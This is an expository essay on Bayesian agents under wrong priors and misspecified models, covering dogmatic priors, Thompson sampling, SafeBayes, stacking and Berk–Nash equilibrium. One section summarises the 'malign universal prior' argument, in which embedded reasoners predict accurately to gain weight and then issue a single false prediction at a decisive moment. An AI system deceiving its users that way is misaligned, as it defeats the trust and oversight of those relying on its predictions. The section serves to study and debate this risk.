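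An averaging agent treats a possible trap like any other gamble. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 a step, and pulling a lever would permanently either raise this to 0.6 or reduce it to 0. If the agent gives the bad case a weight of 0.1, pulling the lever is worth 0.54 a step, so the agent pulls it. At a weight of 0.2, pulling it is worth only 0.48, so the agent doesn't. Only the prior protects the agent from traps, and the prior can also keep it from taking a good action. A reservoir operator who is nearly certain that the dam will burst the first time anyone holds the water will release it every night, and she won't change her mind however much rain and river data she sees.

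For any computable policy, however foolish, Leike and Hutter construct a universal prior that makes AIXI keep following it. They first define a punishing world, which behaves as the ordinary universal mixture predicts while the agent follows the policy. Once the agent departs from the policy, the reward drops to 0 and stays there. They then combine this world with the ordinary mixture, giving the mixture ε times the punishing world's weight, where ε is small.

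While the agent follows the policy, each observation is as likely in the punishing world as under the ordinary mixture, so their relative weights never change. With ε at 0.01, the punishing world keeps a posterior weight of about 0.99. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, departing from the policy is worth at most about 0.0099. Following the policy is worth more whenever its value under the ordinary mixture is above 0.01, so the agent stays on it until its prospects there are almost as bad as the punishment. Leike and Hutter call such a prior dogmatic.

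The result also undermines the argument from undominated policies when the class is this large. On a short list of worlds, dominance rules out some foolish policies, such as releasing water unless there is heavy rain. But for any policy, there are computable worlds that reward it and give its rivals less reward. Leike and Hutter use these worlds to prove that every policy is undominated in the class of all computable environments.

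The theorem proves that dogmatic priors exist, without showing how often one would arise by accident. Presumably nobody would choose one, but the universal prior was supposed to spare people from having to choose, and its definition admits dogmatic versions along with sensible ones. For prediction, changing the computer that defines the prior alters the total error by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter conclude that no equivalent result can hold for AIXI, whose behaviour may depend entirely on that computer.

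### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling was the wrong method for a single night at the reservoir, but it has an advantage over many decisions, because an agent that draws models at random keeps testing them. In the slot-machine problem, a gambler who uses it will occasionally pull the right-hand machine as long as she gives any probability to its being good, so she will find out if it is.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) proves a version of this for environments that may be only partly visible and may never return to an earlier state. The agent draws an environment from its posterior, follows the best policy for that environment until it has covered nearly all the future it cares about at that point, and then draws again. If the class is countable and includes the true environment, the expected gap between the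 agent's future reward and the best attainable from its current position goes to zero. The proof gives no rate of convergence, and there probably isn't one for a class this general.

The expected gap goes to zero, but the gap may not converge to zero on every run. In one example, a better path may open at any future date, and the agent can check for it only by giving up some reward. The agent never stops checking, and each check gives up about as much reward as the last. The expected gap goes to zero only because checks become less likely.

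Low regret requires more than optimality, because an agent in a trap can no longer do better and so counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues assume that the environment is recoverable. In such an environment, an agent that follows the worst possible policy until some late time and then switches to the best one can expect nearly as much from then on as if it had followed the best policy all along. They also require discount weights that stay positive and decrease steadily, and a planning horizon that grows more slowly than time itself. Under these conditions, the average regret per step goes to zero. With an ordinary fixed discount factor, the recovery condition is very demanding, because the horizon never grows and the environment must allow faster and faster recovery. Without the recovery condition, this agent is as vulnerable to traps as any other. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*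 (2016) points out that in general environments an agent can get stuck in a trap, and its regret then keeps growing in proportion to time.

Leike and colleagues note that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore every trap, because any of them might hide a large reward. In the lever example, it would eventually have to pull the lever, even with a weight of 0.2 on disaster. The extra exploration can also reduce reward in safe worlds. They describe a bandit in which one arm always gives a reward slightly below 1, one of n others gives exactly 1, and the rest give nothing. The averaging agent takes the nearly perfect arm and never tries the others. The Thompson agent tries about half of the others before it finds the best. If n is 100 and the nearly perfect arm gives 0.99, the averaging agent's regret over 100 pulls is 1, against about 50 for the Thompson agent.

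### How much a wrong prior costs

Dogmatic priors are an extreme case. Most priors that people use are slightly wrong, and how much utility the agent loses as a result depends on how long it will act. *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning* (Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues, 2021) studies problems where the agent faces many tasks drawn from one population, so there is a correct prior to compare with. Its example is a news site choosing articles for new visitors. The site has a few chances to guess each visitor's taste before the visitor leaves, so theorems about long-run behavior are little help.

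They measure the error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any set of models. For Thompson sampling with H steps per task, average rewards between 0 and 1, and a distance of ε, the wrong prior changes the total expected reward by at most

$$2H^2\varepsilon$$

With a distance of 0.01 and ten steps, the limit is 2 out of a possible 10. With fifty steps it is 50 out of a possible 50, so it rules nothing out. The limit grows with the square of the number of steps because errors compound. At each step there is a small chance that the agent chooses differently than it would have with the right prior. It then sees different data, which can alter everything it does later. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant factor, the limit cannot be improved for the worst priors.

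An agent that solves the Bayes-adaptive problem exactly has a tighter limit on the reward it loses to a wrong prior. Changing the prior by a distance of ε changes the expected total reward of any fixed policy by at most εH. The best policy under the wrong prior therefore falls short of the best policy under the right one by at most 2εH, or 0.2 over ten steps in the same example. But exact planning is rarely possible, and neither limit is useful when the prior is far from the right one, as with a dogmatic prior, which is at a distance of nearly 1 from the prior it distorts.

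Priors often go wrong because of how someone has listed the models. Suppose the reservoir operator doesn't know how to weight her three models, so she gives each one third. The average flood probability is 0.12, and with a flood cost of 100 she releases. She then splits the dry model into two versions that differ only in the name of the river's source. With equal weights of one quarter, the average falls to 0.0925 and she holds, even though she has learned nothing about floods.

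Hutter gives a version with ravens. Suppose an observer spreads her prior evenly over the colours she records. If she records only "black" or "not black", her probability that the first raven will be black is one half. If she records "black", "white" or "coloured", it is one third. The universal prior largely avoids this problem. When a simple rule groups several detailed hypotheses into one, their weights add up to what the grouped hypothesis would have received by itself, to within a constant factor that depends on the computer. If the true model needs 100 more bits on one computer than on another, its weight is lower by a factor of about 10³⁰. This adds only 69 nats to the total log-loss, but it can determine what the agent does before much evidence has come in.

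### Hypotheses that wait for the decisive moment

The limit on log-loss restricts the total error but not when it occurs. Suppose a false model has made the same predictions as the true one so far, has 1,000 times its weight, and differs from it only about tomorrow. The agent will then assign the true model's prediction for tomorrow a probability of about 0.001. This adds 6.9 nats to the log-loss, which is within the limit if the true model's prior weight was one in a million. The false model loses its influence the day after, which is too late if tomorrow's decision was the one that mattered.

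Paul Christiano has argued that the universal prior might contain models that fail like this on purpose. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, develops the argument. The universal prior penalises long programs but not long running times, so a short program can simulate an entire universe. Intelligent beings would evolve in some of these universes, and they might work out that their behaviour affects the predictions of anyone who uses the universal prior elsewhere. They could predict such a user's observations correctly to gain weight, then give a false prediction when an important decision depended on it. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a set-up in which people ask a predictor what somebody in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year, and then rely on the answer.

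Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify a universe that contains such beings. The facts that pick out an important decision made with the universal prior might take a million bytes to specify. Any program that fits those facts has to be about that long, so it would have plenty of room to specify a universe whose inhabitants care about the decision. If the true model also takes a million bytes, the limit on total log-loss is about 5.5 million nats, which is far too loose to rule out a few disastrous predictions.

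One natural objection is that a program which predicts well and then cheats must be longer than one which only predicts well. Xu answers that nobody has to write the cheating into the program, because the beings inside it would think of it themselves. Simulating other people's worlds would also take a lot of computation, and beings with opposite aims might cancel out one another's influence. Xu replies that some universes have computing power to spare, and that a single simple universe might outweigh its competitors on any given decision. In *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objects that the universal prior is not computable. Strictly speaking, beings inside a computable program can therefore neither use it nor simulate anybody who does, and would have to use approximations.

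In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth (2025) takes the argument more seriously after first rejecting it. The universal prior does not assume that the predictor is a machine inside the world it predicts. It doesn't favor observations made on a planet with decision-makers over observations from the middle of a star, so an honest model needs extra bits to pick out such a planet. The manipulators' hypothesis avoids most of those extra bits, because decision-makers are the only targets that interest them. Even so, Wyeth guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. The manipulators' universe must be simple, evolve life fairly early, have enormous computing power and contain beings who care about influencing other universes. Their hypothesis also loses weight every time an important moment passes without interference.

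The dispute depends on the relative lengths of programs that nobody has written, so estimates like Xu's do little to resolve it. In the comments on Wyeth's essay, one reader argued that a computable version of the method, restricted to programs of limited length and running time, would be safe because the limit on total error still applies. Another replied that a predictor with its own goals could wait as long as it liked before making the one false prediction that served them. The second reader is right on that narrow point, because a limit on total error does not rule out a single large error.

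## What happens when every model in the class is wrong?

An averaging agent whose models are all false usually becomes nearly certain of one of them and then acts as though it were true. This happens even when the agent's actions have no effect on the data it sees. According to Gelman and Shalizi, the effect of a wrong model class on the quantities a scientist cares about can range from nonexistent to profound.

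A weaker form of the guarantee on total log-loss still holds. The mixture's total exceeds that of the best-fitting model by at most ln(1/w), where w is now that model's prior weight. This bound helps little if the best-fitting model predicts poorly, or if the agent's decisions depend on something that hardly affects log-loss.

### Where the weight goes

The basic result is more than half a century old. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up on the best-fitting models, a set he called the asymptotic carrier. Gelman and Shalizi give an approximate formula for how fast the weight moves there:

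$$P(M \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(M)\, e^{-n\,(D(M) - D^*)}$$

Here n is the number of observations, D(M) is the model's KL divergence from the truth per observation, and D* is the smallest divergence in the class. How fast a model loses weight relative to the best one depends only on the gap between their divergences, however far the best model is from the truth. If a model is worse than the best by 0.01 nats per observation, its relative weight falls by a factor of about 22,000 over 1,000 observations.

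If several models tie for the best fit, the posterior may not converge to any one of them. Berk (1970), in *Consistency a Posteriori*, gave conditions under which it converges to a single point. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended the result to much larger model classes, under conditions on the size of the class and how much prior weight lies near the best-fitting models.

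The agent cannot anticipate any of this. Gelman and Shalizi point out that because the agent is certain that one of its models is true, its prior gives probability zero to the data sets that would keep it from finding the truth.

### A fair coin and two biased models

Suppose a coin is fair, and an agent has two models of it, one giving heads a probability of 0.25 and the other 0.75. The agent starts with equal weight on each model, so its average probability of heads is 0.5, which is correct.

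Once the agent starts to learn, each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.75 model by 3, and each tail divides them by 3. With 55 heads and 45 tails, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the odds are 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. In about 37% of runs of 100 tosses, the odds in favour of either model are at least that high, and the agent's probability of heads is then almost exactly 0.75 or 0.25.

More tosses make this worse. The typical difference between heads and tails grows with the square root of the number of tosses. It is around 100 after 10,000 tosses, which gives odds of about 5 × 10⁴⁷ to 1. The model with more weight also keeps changing. On average, the weights become equal again about 7 times in the first 100 tosses and about 80 times in the first 10,000, and this never stops happening.

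Both models have the same KL divergence from the truth, about 0.144, so Berk's theorem allows the posterior to alternate between them. *Likelihood ratio model selection* (2020) calls this Berk's paradox. The two models do equally well over many repetitions, but the posterior from any one data set does not reveal this tie. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, analyse a version with chances of 0.2 and 0.8. They mention a conjecture that the same effect explains why Bayesian reconstructions of evolutionary trees are often overconfident.

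The overconfidence costs the agent money if it bets. Suppose that before each toss it can pay 0.70 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads or for one that pays 1 on tails. Each ticket's true expected value is 0.50. The agent buys a ticket whenever it gives a side a probability above 0.70, which happens when the counts of heads and tails differ by three or more. Over the first 100 tosses, it buys about 66 tickets on average and loses about 13 in total, though it expects a profit on every ticket. An agent that ignored the evidence and kept its equal weights would buy none. Bervoets, Faure and Renou argue more generally that, in Berk's setting, an agent learning on its own may benefit from departing from Bayes' rule.

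Learning is also slower when every model in the class is wrong, even if one is clearly better. If the coin lands heads with probability 0.6, the 0.75 model fits better, and the posterior eventually concentrates on it. But after 50 tosses, the 0.25 model still fits the data at least as well in about a tenth of runs. If the 0.75 model were true, this would happen in about one run in 8,000.

### The best-fitting model can give the wrong action

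In the coin example, neither model deserved the agent's confidence. An agent can also be worse off because it becomes confident in the best-fitting model. Suppose each round has one of three outcomes, two ordinary and the third a disaster that costs 100. Insurance costs 1 a round and covers the whole loss. The agent sees the outcome whether or not it is insured.

| | First ordinary outcome | Second ordinary outcome | Disaster | KL divergence | Expected loss if uninsured |
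|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Model A | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 0.041 | 0.1 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.099 | 2.0 |

Model B is badly wrong about the ordinary outcomes but exactly right about the disaster, which is all that matters for this decision. An agent using B would correctly buy insurance. Model A understates the chance of disaster by a factor of 20, so an agent using it would go without insurance.

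The posterior concentrates on model A. Each disaster divides the odds in favour of A by 20, but each pair of ordinary outcomes, one of each kind, multiplies them by about 1.27, and there are 24 or 25 such pairs for every disaster. These odds therefore rise about 18-fold over 50 typical rounds. After 1,000 rounds they are about 10²⁵ to 1, and the agent loses 2 a round on average when it could lose only 1.

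KL divergence does not depend on how bad an outcome is. Because the disaster is rare and its probability enters through a logarithm, a model can be very wrong about it and still fit well overall. A model that split the rest of its probability evenly between the ordinary outcomes could understate the chance of disaster by a factor of 380 and still fit better than B.

With some other models and losses, the two kinds of accuracy coincide. If a model has normally distributed errors with a fixed variance, its log-loss is a constant multiple of its squared error, plus another constant. The line with the lowest average log-loss is then also the line with the lowest average squared error. Someone who only wants predictions with small squared error might therefore expect Bayes' rule to be safe even if some of the model's assumptions are wrong.

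### A regression that should have been safe

Grünwald and van Ommen tested that expectation. In their simplest experiment, each data point depends on a fair coin flip. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is zero plus some noise. On tails, both x and y are exactly zero. The statistician fits polynomial curves of degree up to 50 and averages over them. Her class includes the correct curve, which is a flat line at zero, and her prior gives simple curves plenty of weight. Her only mistake is assuming that the noise has the same spread everywhere.

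With 100 data points, about half of them at exactly zero, the average curve over her posterior swings well away from the correct line, even though the points at zero lie on it. When Grünwald and van Ommen left out the points at zero, so that her assumption about the noise was correct, the same method worked very well.

In their main experiments, y depended on four inputs, and the candidate models used up to 50. Half of the points were again exactly zero, and the rest had noise with a variance of 1/20. For comparison, they ran the same test with noise of variance 1/40 on every point, so that the average noise was the same. They averaged the results over 30 runs. When the models' noise assumption was correct, Bayesian averaging did very well. When it was wrong, the average squared error up to about 100 observations was about three times that of the best model. Bayesian averaging also put most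 of its weight on models with too many inputs and overestimated its accuracy.

It recovered given enough data, but recovery took far more data with 100 possible inputs than with 50. Under the correct noise assumption, the extra inputs made no difference. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that it would never recover with unlimited inputs. Their experiments suggest this but don't prove it. Grünwald and John Langford had proved a similar failure in 2007 for a more artificial classification problem.

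The guarantee on log-loss held throughout. The mixture even had a lower total log-loss than the best single model, which Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. By about 90 observations, it led by a margin to which the statistician's own prior gave a probability below e⁻³⁰. It gained this lead by predicting a very small spread at x = 0, where half of the data lay, which outweighed its losses elsewhere. For each single model in the class, low log-loss implies low squared error, but this need not hold for a mixture of many models, which can behave unlike any of them.

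Grünwald and van Ommen call the example "evilly chosen" and say further study is needed to learn whether real data often behave this way. With a different standard prior, the problem appeared only after they raised the share of points at zero, and it was weaker when those points were only close to zero. The experiment still refutes the common belief that Bayes' rule is always safe when the model is only slightly wrong and has plenty of sensible members.

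### What a posterior over false models means

A posterior weight cannot be the probability that a model is true if the agent knows that none of them is. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews another reading. Bayes' rule gives the distribution q over models that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{M \sim q}\big[-\log P(\text{data} \mid M)\big] + D(q \,\|\, \text{prior})$$

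The left-hand term measures how badly the models fit the data, and the right-hand term measures how far q is from the prior. This makes sense even if none of the models is true. Jewson concludes that the posterior remains valid for anyone who agrees that the sum measures how suitable a set of beliefs is. The insurance problem gives good reason to disagree, because the sum does not include the cost of a disaster.

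This reading does not ensure that the posterior's uncertainty is the right size, either. Suppose a scientist measures a length 100 times and assumes the errors have a standard deviation of 1, when it is really 2. Her posterior has a standard deviation of about 0.1, but her average measurement varies between experiments with a standard deviation of 0.2. Her 95% intervals therefore contain the true length only about 67% of the time. More measurements would shrink the intervals without improving that percentage. Jewson says more data generally cannot fix a wrong model, although it does reduce the influence of a wrong prior.

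### Learning more slowly

The simplest repair is to make the data count for less. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

$$P_\eta(M \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(M)\, P(\text{data} \mid M)^{\eta}$$

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the agent learns nothing. The scientist can correct her intervals with η = 1/4, which doubles their width. If she also weighs the object and has judged her scale's errors correctly, the same learning rate would make her intervals for the weight twice as wide as they should be. Jewson notes that one learning rate cannot in general give the right spread for every unknown quantity.

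With the fair coin and η = 0.1, a lead of ten heads gives odds of 3 to 1 instead of 59,049 to 1. But a fixed learning rate only postpones the problem. After 10,000 tosses, the typical odds are again 59,049 to 1. To prevent this, η would have to fall roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses.

Choosing the learning rate η by Bayesian means fails. When Grünwald and van Ommen chose the value that gave the mixture the lowest log-loss, they got values close to 1, because the mixture's log-loss was already misleadingly low. Their alternative, SafeBayes, goes through the data in order for each of a range of learning rates. Before each observation, it computes the tempered posterior from the earlier ones. It then records the average log-loss, on the new observation, of predicting with a single model drawn from that posterior. SafeBayes selects the learning rate with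 the lowest total.

Someone who predicts with a single model cannot benefit from mixing models that are wrong in different ways. If the posterior is spread over models that disagree, a randomly drawn model has much higher log-loss than the mixture, and SafeBayes sets a lower learning rate. In the main experiment it usually set the rate to about 0.4. Its squared error was far lower than ordinary averaging's when the noise assumption was wrong and only slightly higher when it was right.

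The proof that SafeBayes converges requires a limit on how much any two models can differ in the probability they assign to an outcome. The bell curves in the experiment have no such limit. The proof also applies to an average of the posteriors computed along the way, not to the final posterior. Jewson lists other ways to set the learning rate, including some designed to make 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time.

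Coarsening sets the learning rate by deciding in advance how much misfit to tolerate. Jeffrey Miller and David Dunson proposed updating on the event that data from the model come close to the observed data, instead of matching them exactly. If KL divergence measures the closeness, and the allowed gap has an exponential distribution with mean 1/α, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with

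$$\eta = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + n}$$

However many observations there are, they then carry no more weight than α observations would. With α = 10, the typical odds between the two coin models after 10,000 tosses are only about 1.1 to 1. But the agent never becomes certain of a model, even if that model is exactly right. To choose α, it also has to know roughly how wrong its models are.

*Robust model selection using likelihood as data* (2026) treats the log-likelihood of each observation as data. It computes a posterior for each model's average log-loss and can keep every model whose average loss is within a chosen tolerance of the best. With 55 heads in 100 tosses, the two coin models differ in average log-loss by about 0.11 nats, with a standard error of about the same size. This gives odds of roughly five to one that the 0.75 model fits better, which is far more reasonable for 55 heads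 than 59,049 to one.

### Stacking

Slower learning still moves the weight towards a single model, when the best predictor may be a combination of several. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues recommend stacking in such cases. The statistician fits each model with one observation left out, predicts that observation, and repeats this for all the others. She then chooses the weights that give the combined predictions the best total score:

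$$\max_{w} \; \sum_{i} \log \sum_{M} w_M\, P(y_i \mid \text{all data except } y_i, M)$$

These weights measure how much each model contributes to the combined forecast, not how strongly anyone believes the model is true. With 55 heads in 100 tosses, stacking gives the 0.75 model a weight of 0.6, so the combined probability of heads is 0.55. As the tosses accumulate, the models stay fixed, but their weights approach one half each and the forecast approaches the true probability.

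Stacking needs enough data to fit the weights, and it needs future observations to resemble past ones. It also chooses weights for predicting one observation at a time, but an agent that plans to learn between actions needs good predictions for whole sequences.

The choice of score matters too. In Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments, leave-one-out testing chose a good learning rate with squared error and a very bad one with log-loss. Log-loss is also the wrong score for the insurance problem. Stacking with log-loss gives model A a weight of about 0.74. The combined forecast has a KL divergence of 0.016, much better than A's 0.041, but it puts the chance of disaster at 0.0059. Insurance is worth buying only if that chance is above 0.01, so the agent still doesn't buy it.

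### Scoring models by the loss that matters

Log-loss can be replaced altogether. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, argue that an agent can validly update its beliefs through any loss function that connects the unknown quantity to the data:

$$P(\theta \mid \text{data}) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\, e^{-\eta \sum_i \text{loss}(\theta,\, y_i)}$$

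Here θ is whatever the agent wants to learn about, and it need not define a full probability model. With log-loss and η = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule.

Grünwald and van Ommen describe applying this to decisions by scoring each model on the loss from the action that is optimal under it. A typical run of 1,000 insurance rounds has 20 disasters. Over that run, going without insurance, which is optimal under model A, costs 2,000, and buying it, which is optimal under model B, costs 1,000. With η = 0.01, the odds in favour of B are e¹⁰, or about 22,000 to 1.

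| Method, after 1,000 typical rounds | Weight on model A | Average chance of disaster | Does the agent insure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | nearly 1 | 0.0010 | no |
| Tempered, η = 0.1 | 0.997 | 0.0011 | no |
| Coarsened, α = 10 | 0.64 | 0.0078 | no |
| Stacking by log-loss | 0.74 | 0.0059 | no |
| Loss-based, η = 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.0200 | yes |

Tempering and coarsening fail here because the agent still moves towards model A, only more slowly. Stacking would lead the agent to buy insurance if the score were the money lost instead of log-loss.

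The agent has to choose η to match the scale of the loss, because counting the same losses in cents instead of dollars would multiply the exponent by 100. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) stresses that the loss must be calibrated against the prior for the posterior to keep a probabilistic meaning. With η = 1, ten rounds without a disaster would give odds of 22,000 to 1 against insuring. With η = 0.0001, even 1,000 such rounds would hardly change the weights.

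The agent must also know what each action would have cost in each round. It does here, because it sees disasters whether or not it is insured. But it can learn about disasters only by waiting for them to happen. It has a 36% chance of seeing none in 50 rounds, in which case insurance looks like a waste of money. With a probability model that used other evidence, such as the condition of a dam, the agent might have recognized the danger. Loss-based weights also apply to only one decision, so the agent has to recompute them if the price of insurance changes.

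Many of the other losses that Jewson reviews are instead meant to limit the influence of observations to which a model gives a tiny probability. Log-loss can become very large for such an observation, so a single faulty measurement can determine which model scores best. Limiting that influence makes sense when unusual observations are mistakes, but in the insurance problem they are the disasters. Total variation distance, one of the alternatives Jewson lists, is 0.019 between model A and the truth and 0.21 between model B and the truth. By that measure A is about eleven times closer than B, compared with about 2.4 times closer by KL divergence.

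So among these methods, those that score models by the consequences of acting on them improve decisions. The others do so only when log-loss and the agent's own losses largely agree. Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments measured squared error and how well each method judged its own accuracy. They do not show how SafeBayes would handle a decision in which one kind of mistake is a hundred times worse than another.

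### Keeping a bad part away from a good one

Large models often combine parts built by different specialists, and a fault in one part can spoil the estimates in another. Suppose a reliable gauge has measured a river's level 100 times, and a second gauge, which reads one metre too high, has measured it 1,000 times. If each reading has a random error of one metre, the reliable gauge alone gives an estimate with a standard error of 0.1 metres. A joint model that assumes both gauges are accurate gives an estimate about 0.9 metres too high, even though its calculated standard error falls to 0.03 metres.

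In *Better together*, Jacob, Murray and colleagues (2017) study letting information flow in only one direction instead. Researchers who model a drug, for example, usually trust their model of how the body processes it more than their model of its effects. They can estimate the first model from its own data and use that estimate, with its uncertainty, in the second without letting the second change it. Statisticians call this cutting feedback. It gives up useful information if the joint model is right, so Jacob and colleagues propose choosing between the joint and cut versions by their expected utility, estimated from the available data. Their default utility is again a logarithmic score, but the method allows others, and for a decision like the insurance problem the agent should use its own utility.

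### Checking the model against the data

Jewson says that a better model would remove many of these problems, though even very complex models may be wrong. Improving the current model still requires finding out what is wrong with it, and posterior weights cannot show this because they only compare the models in the class.

Gelman and Shalizi recommend posterior predictive checks. The statistician draws a model from the posterior, simulates a data set of the same size as the real one, and repeats this many times. She then compares the simulated data with the real data, preferably in graphs. She can also choose a summary T, such as the number of heads, and calculate

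$$P\big(T(\text{simulated data}) > T(\text{real data}) \mid \text{real data}\big)$$

A probability very close to 0 or 1 means that the fitted model would hardly ever produce data like the real data. With 55 heads in 100 tosses, the odds in favour of the 0.75 model are 59,049 to 1. But simulations from that model average 75 heads and give 55 or fewer in under one case in 10,000, so the check reveals the error.

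The statistician has to choose the right summary of the data to check. In 1,000 insurance rounds, model A predicts the first ordinary outcome about 500 times, and it occurred 490 times, which is unremarkable. But the model also predicts about one disaster, and there were 20. An agent that checked only the common outcome would keep model A. Gelman and Shalizi advise designing each check to find an error that would undermine the conclusion at issue. They take for granted that the model is false and use checks to find out how it fails.

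Statisticians can check a model without having a rival to compare it with. Gelman and Shalizi give the example of physicists at the start of the twentieth century, who could tell from Mercury's orbit and other anomalies that something was wrong with Newtonian physics before they had relativity or quantum mechanics. Some statisticians object that these checks have too little power to detect faults, because they use the same data to fit the model and to test it.

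If a check shows that every model in the class is wrong, the statistician still has to invent a better one. If she must act before she has one, she may want a decision rule that relies less on the models. A check also uses only the data she has, so it cannot reveal an error about an action that nobody has tried.

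## What happens when a wrong model decides which data are collected?

An agent that sees every disaster, whether or not it is insured, gets the same evidence whatever it believes, but a seller sees only how customers respond to the price she chose. Her beliefs determine the price, and the price determines the data she gets. If all her models are wrong, which of them fits the data best can depend on the price.

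Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give the example of an instructor who praises or criticises a student's first performance and then watches a second. The two performances are independent, and nothing she says affects the second. But she mostly criticises poor performances, and a better one usually follows, so criticism seems to help. Praise seems to do harm for the same reason. Her models leave out this regression to the mean, so she attributes the changes to her words and starts to criticise some above-average performances too. If she faced no penalty for undeserved criticism, she would end up criticising everyone.

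### Berk–Nash equilibrium

Berk's theorem says where the posterior goes when the data arrive regardless of what the agent does. Esponda and Pouzo extend it to agents whose actions affect the data. Let σ(a) be the share of the time that the agent takes action a. The misfit of a model M is then its KL divergence from the truth after each action, averaged over the actions:

$$K(\sigma, M) = \sum_a \sigma(a)\, D(\text{truth}_a \,\|\, M_a)$$

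An action the agent never takes has no weight in this sum, so a model can be badly wrong about it without fitting any worse.

The shares σ are a Berk–Nash equilibrium if there is a set of weights μ on the models that meets two conditions:

- every action with σ(a) > 0 has the highest expected utility, averaged over the models with weights μ;
- μ gives weight only to models with the smallest K(σ, M).

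In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, the agent's actions are best given its beliefs, and its beliefs best fit the data those actions produce. An ordinary Nash equilibrium has the same first condition but requires correct beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo prove that, with finitely many actions and some technical conditions, at least one Berk–Nash equilibrium exists. Sometimes the only equilibrium is a mixture of actions.

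One of their examples is a government that chooses a rate of inflation. Unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than the public expected, but the government thinks higher inflation lowers unemployment even when the public expects it. Suppose unemployment averages 6%, each point of surprise inflation lowers it by half a point, and the government wants to minimise the sum of the squares of the two rates. The public forecasts the policy correctly, so the only surprises are random shocks. Because of these shocks, an extra point of inflation in the data goes with half a point less unemployment. The government therefore settles on 3% inflation, where it believes the harm from any more inflation would outweigh the benefit of lower unemployment. Average unemployment is 6%, as its model predicts, but it would also be 6% with no inflation.

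Wrong models can also be harmless. In an example from Esponda and Pouzo, a taxpayer's rate rises with her income, but she assumes that the rate on each extra pound is constant. She still learns the correct rate near her own income and works the right amount. If she instead mistakes her average rate for the rate on extra income, she works too much.

### A seller who never settles

Suppose a seller charges each customer either 1 or 2 and wants as much revenue as possible from that customer. She has two models of demand, and both are wrong.

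| | Chance of a sale at price 1 | Chance of a sale at price 2 | Revenue per customer at price 1 | Revenue per customer at price 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep model | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Flat model | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Truth | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

If her weight on the steep model is w, she expects 0.5 + 0.3w from price 1 and 0.8 − 0.4w from price 2. The two are equal at w = 3/7. Above that weight she charges 1, the better price, and below it she charges 2.

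Each model is least accurate at the price that would be best if that model were true. At price 1, the true chance of a sale is 0.55, much closer to the flat model's 0.50 than to the steep model's 0.80. At price 2, it is 0.25, closer to the steep model's 0.20 than to the flat model's 0.40. So charging 1 tends to shift posterior weight to the flat model, which leads her to charge 2, and charging 2 tends to shift the weight back to the steep model.

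| What happens | True probability at that price | Odds in favour of the steep model are multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Sale at price 1 | 0.55 | 1.6 |
| No sale at price 1 | 0.45 | 0.4 |
| Sale at price 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| No sale at price 2 | 0.75 | 1.33 |

Suppose she starts with equal weights and charges 1. If the first customer doesn't buy, the odds fall from 1 to 0.4. That is below the switching point of 0.75 (the odds at w = 3/7), so she charges 2. If the next three customers don't buy either, the odds rise to 0.53, 0.71 and 0.95, so she goes back to charging 1.

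To find how often she charges each price in the long run, take the logarithm of the odds, so that each customer adds a number instead of multiplying by one. The average change per customer is

$$\text{price 1:}\quad 0.55\ln 1.6 + 0.45\ln 0.4 = -0.1538$$

$$\text{price 2:}\quad 0.25\ln 0.5 + 0.75\ln 1.33 = +0.0425$$

The log-odds drift down when she charges 1 and up when she charges 2. They therefore keep returning to the switching point, and over a long run the average change must be zero. If s is the share of customers to whom she charges 1, then

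$$-0.1538\,s + 0.0425\,(1-s) = 0, \qquad s = \frac{0.0425}{0.1963} \approx 0.22$$

She charges the better price only about 22% of the time and earns 0.511 per customer instead of 0.55. If she had ignored all the evidence and kept her equal starting weights, she would have charged 1 every time.

These shares are the only Berk–Nash equilibrium. At 22% the two models have the same misfit, about 0.040, so the second condition allows any weights on them, including the 3/7 that makes the seller indifferent between the prices. Her belief never settles there, because every customer changes her odds by at least a third, so the equilibrium describes the long-run shares rather than her belief on any particular day.

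The calculation of the share doesn't use the switching weight of 3/7. Slower learning also leaves the share at 22%, because a fixed learning rate η, as in a tempered posterior, multiplies both drifts by the same number.

### More exploration does not fix it

The gambler who gave up on a good slot machine had the true model in her class but stopped collecting the data that would have revealed it. Economists call such a resting point a self-confirming equilibrium, which is a special case of Berk–Nash equilibrium. The seller's problem is different because she keeps trying both prices forever.

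After 10,000 customers, her records would show sales rates of about 55% at price 1 and 25% at price 2. Anyone who kept a separate tally for each price would see fairly clearly that price 1 earns more and that neither model is right. The seller can't learn this by updating, because neither of her models includes that pair of rates.

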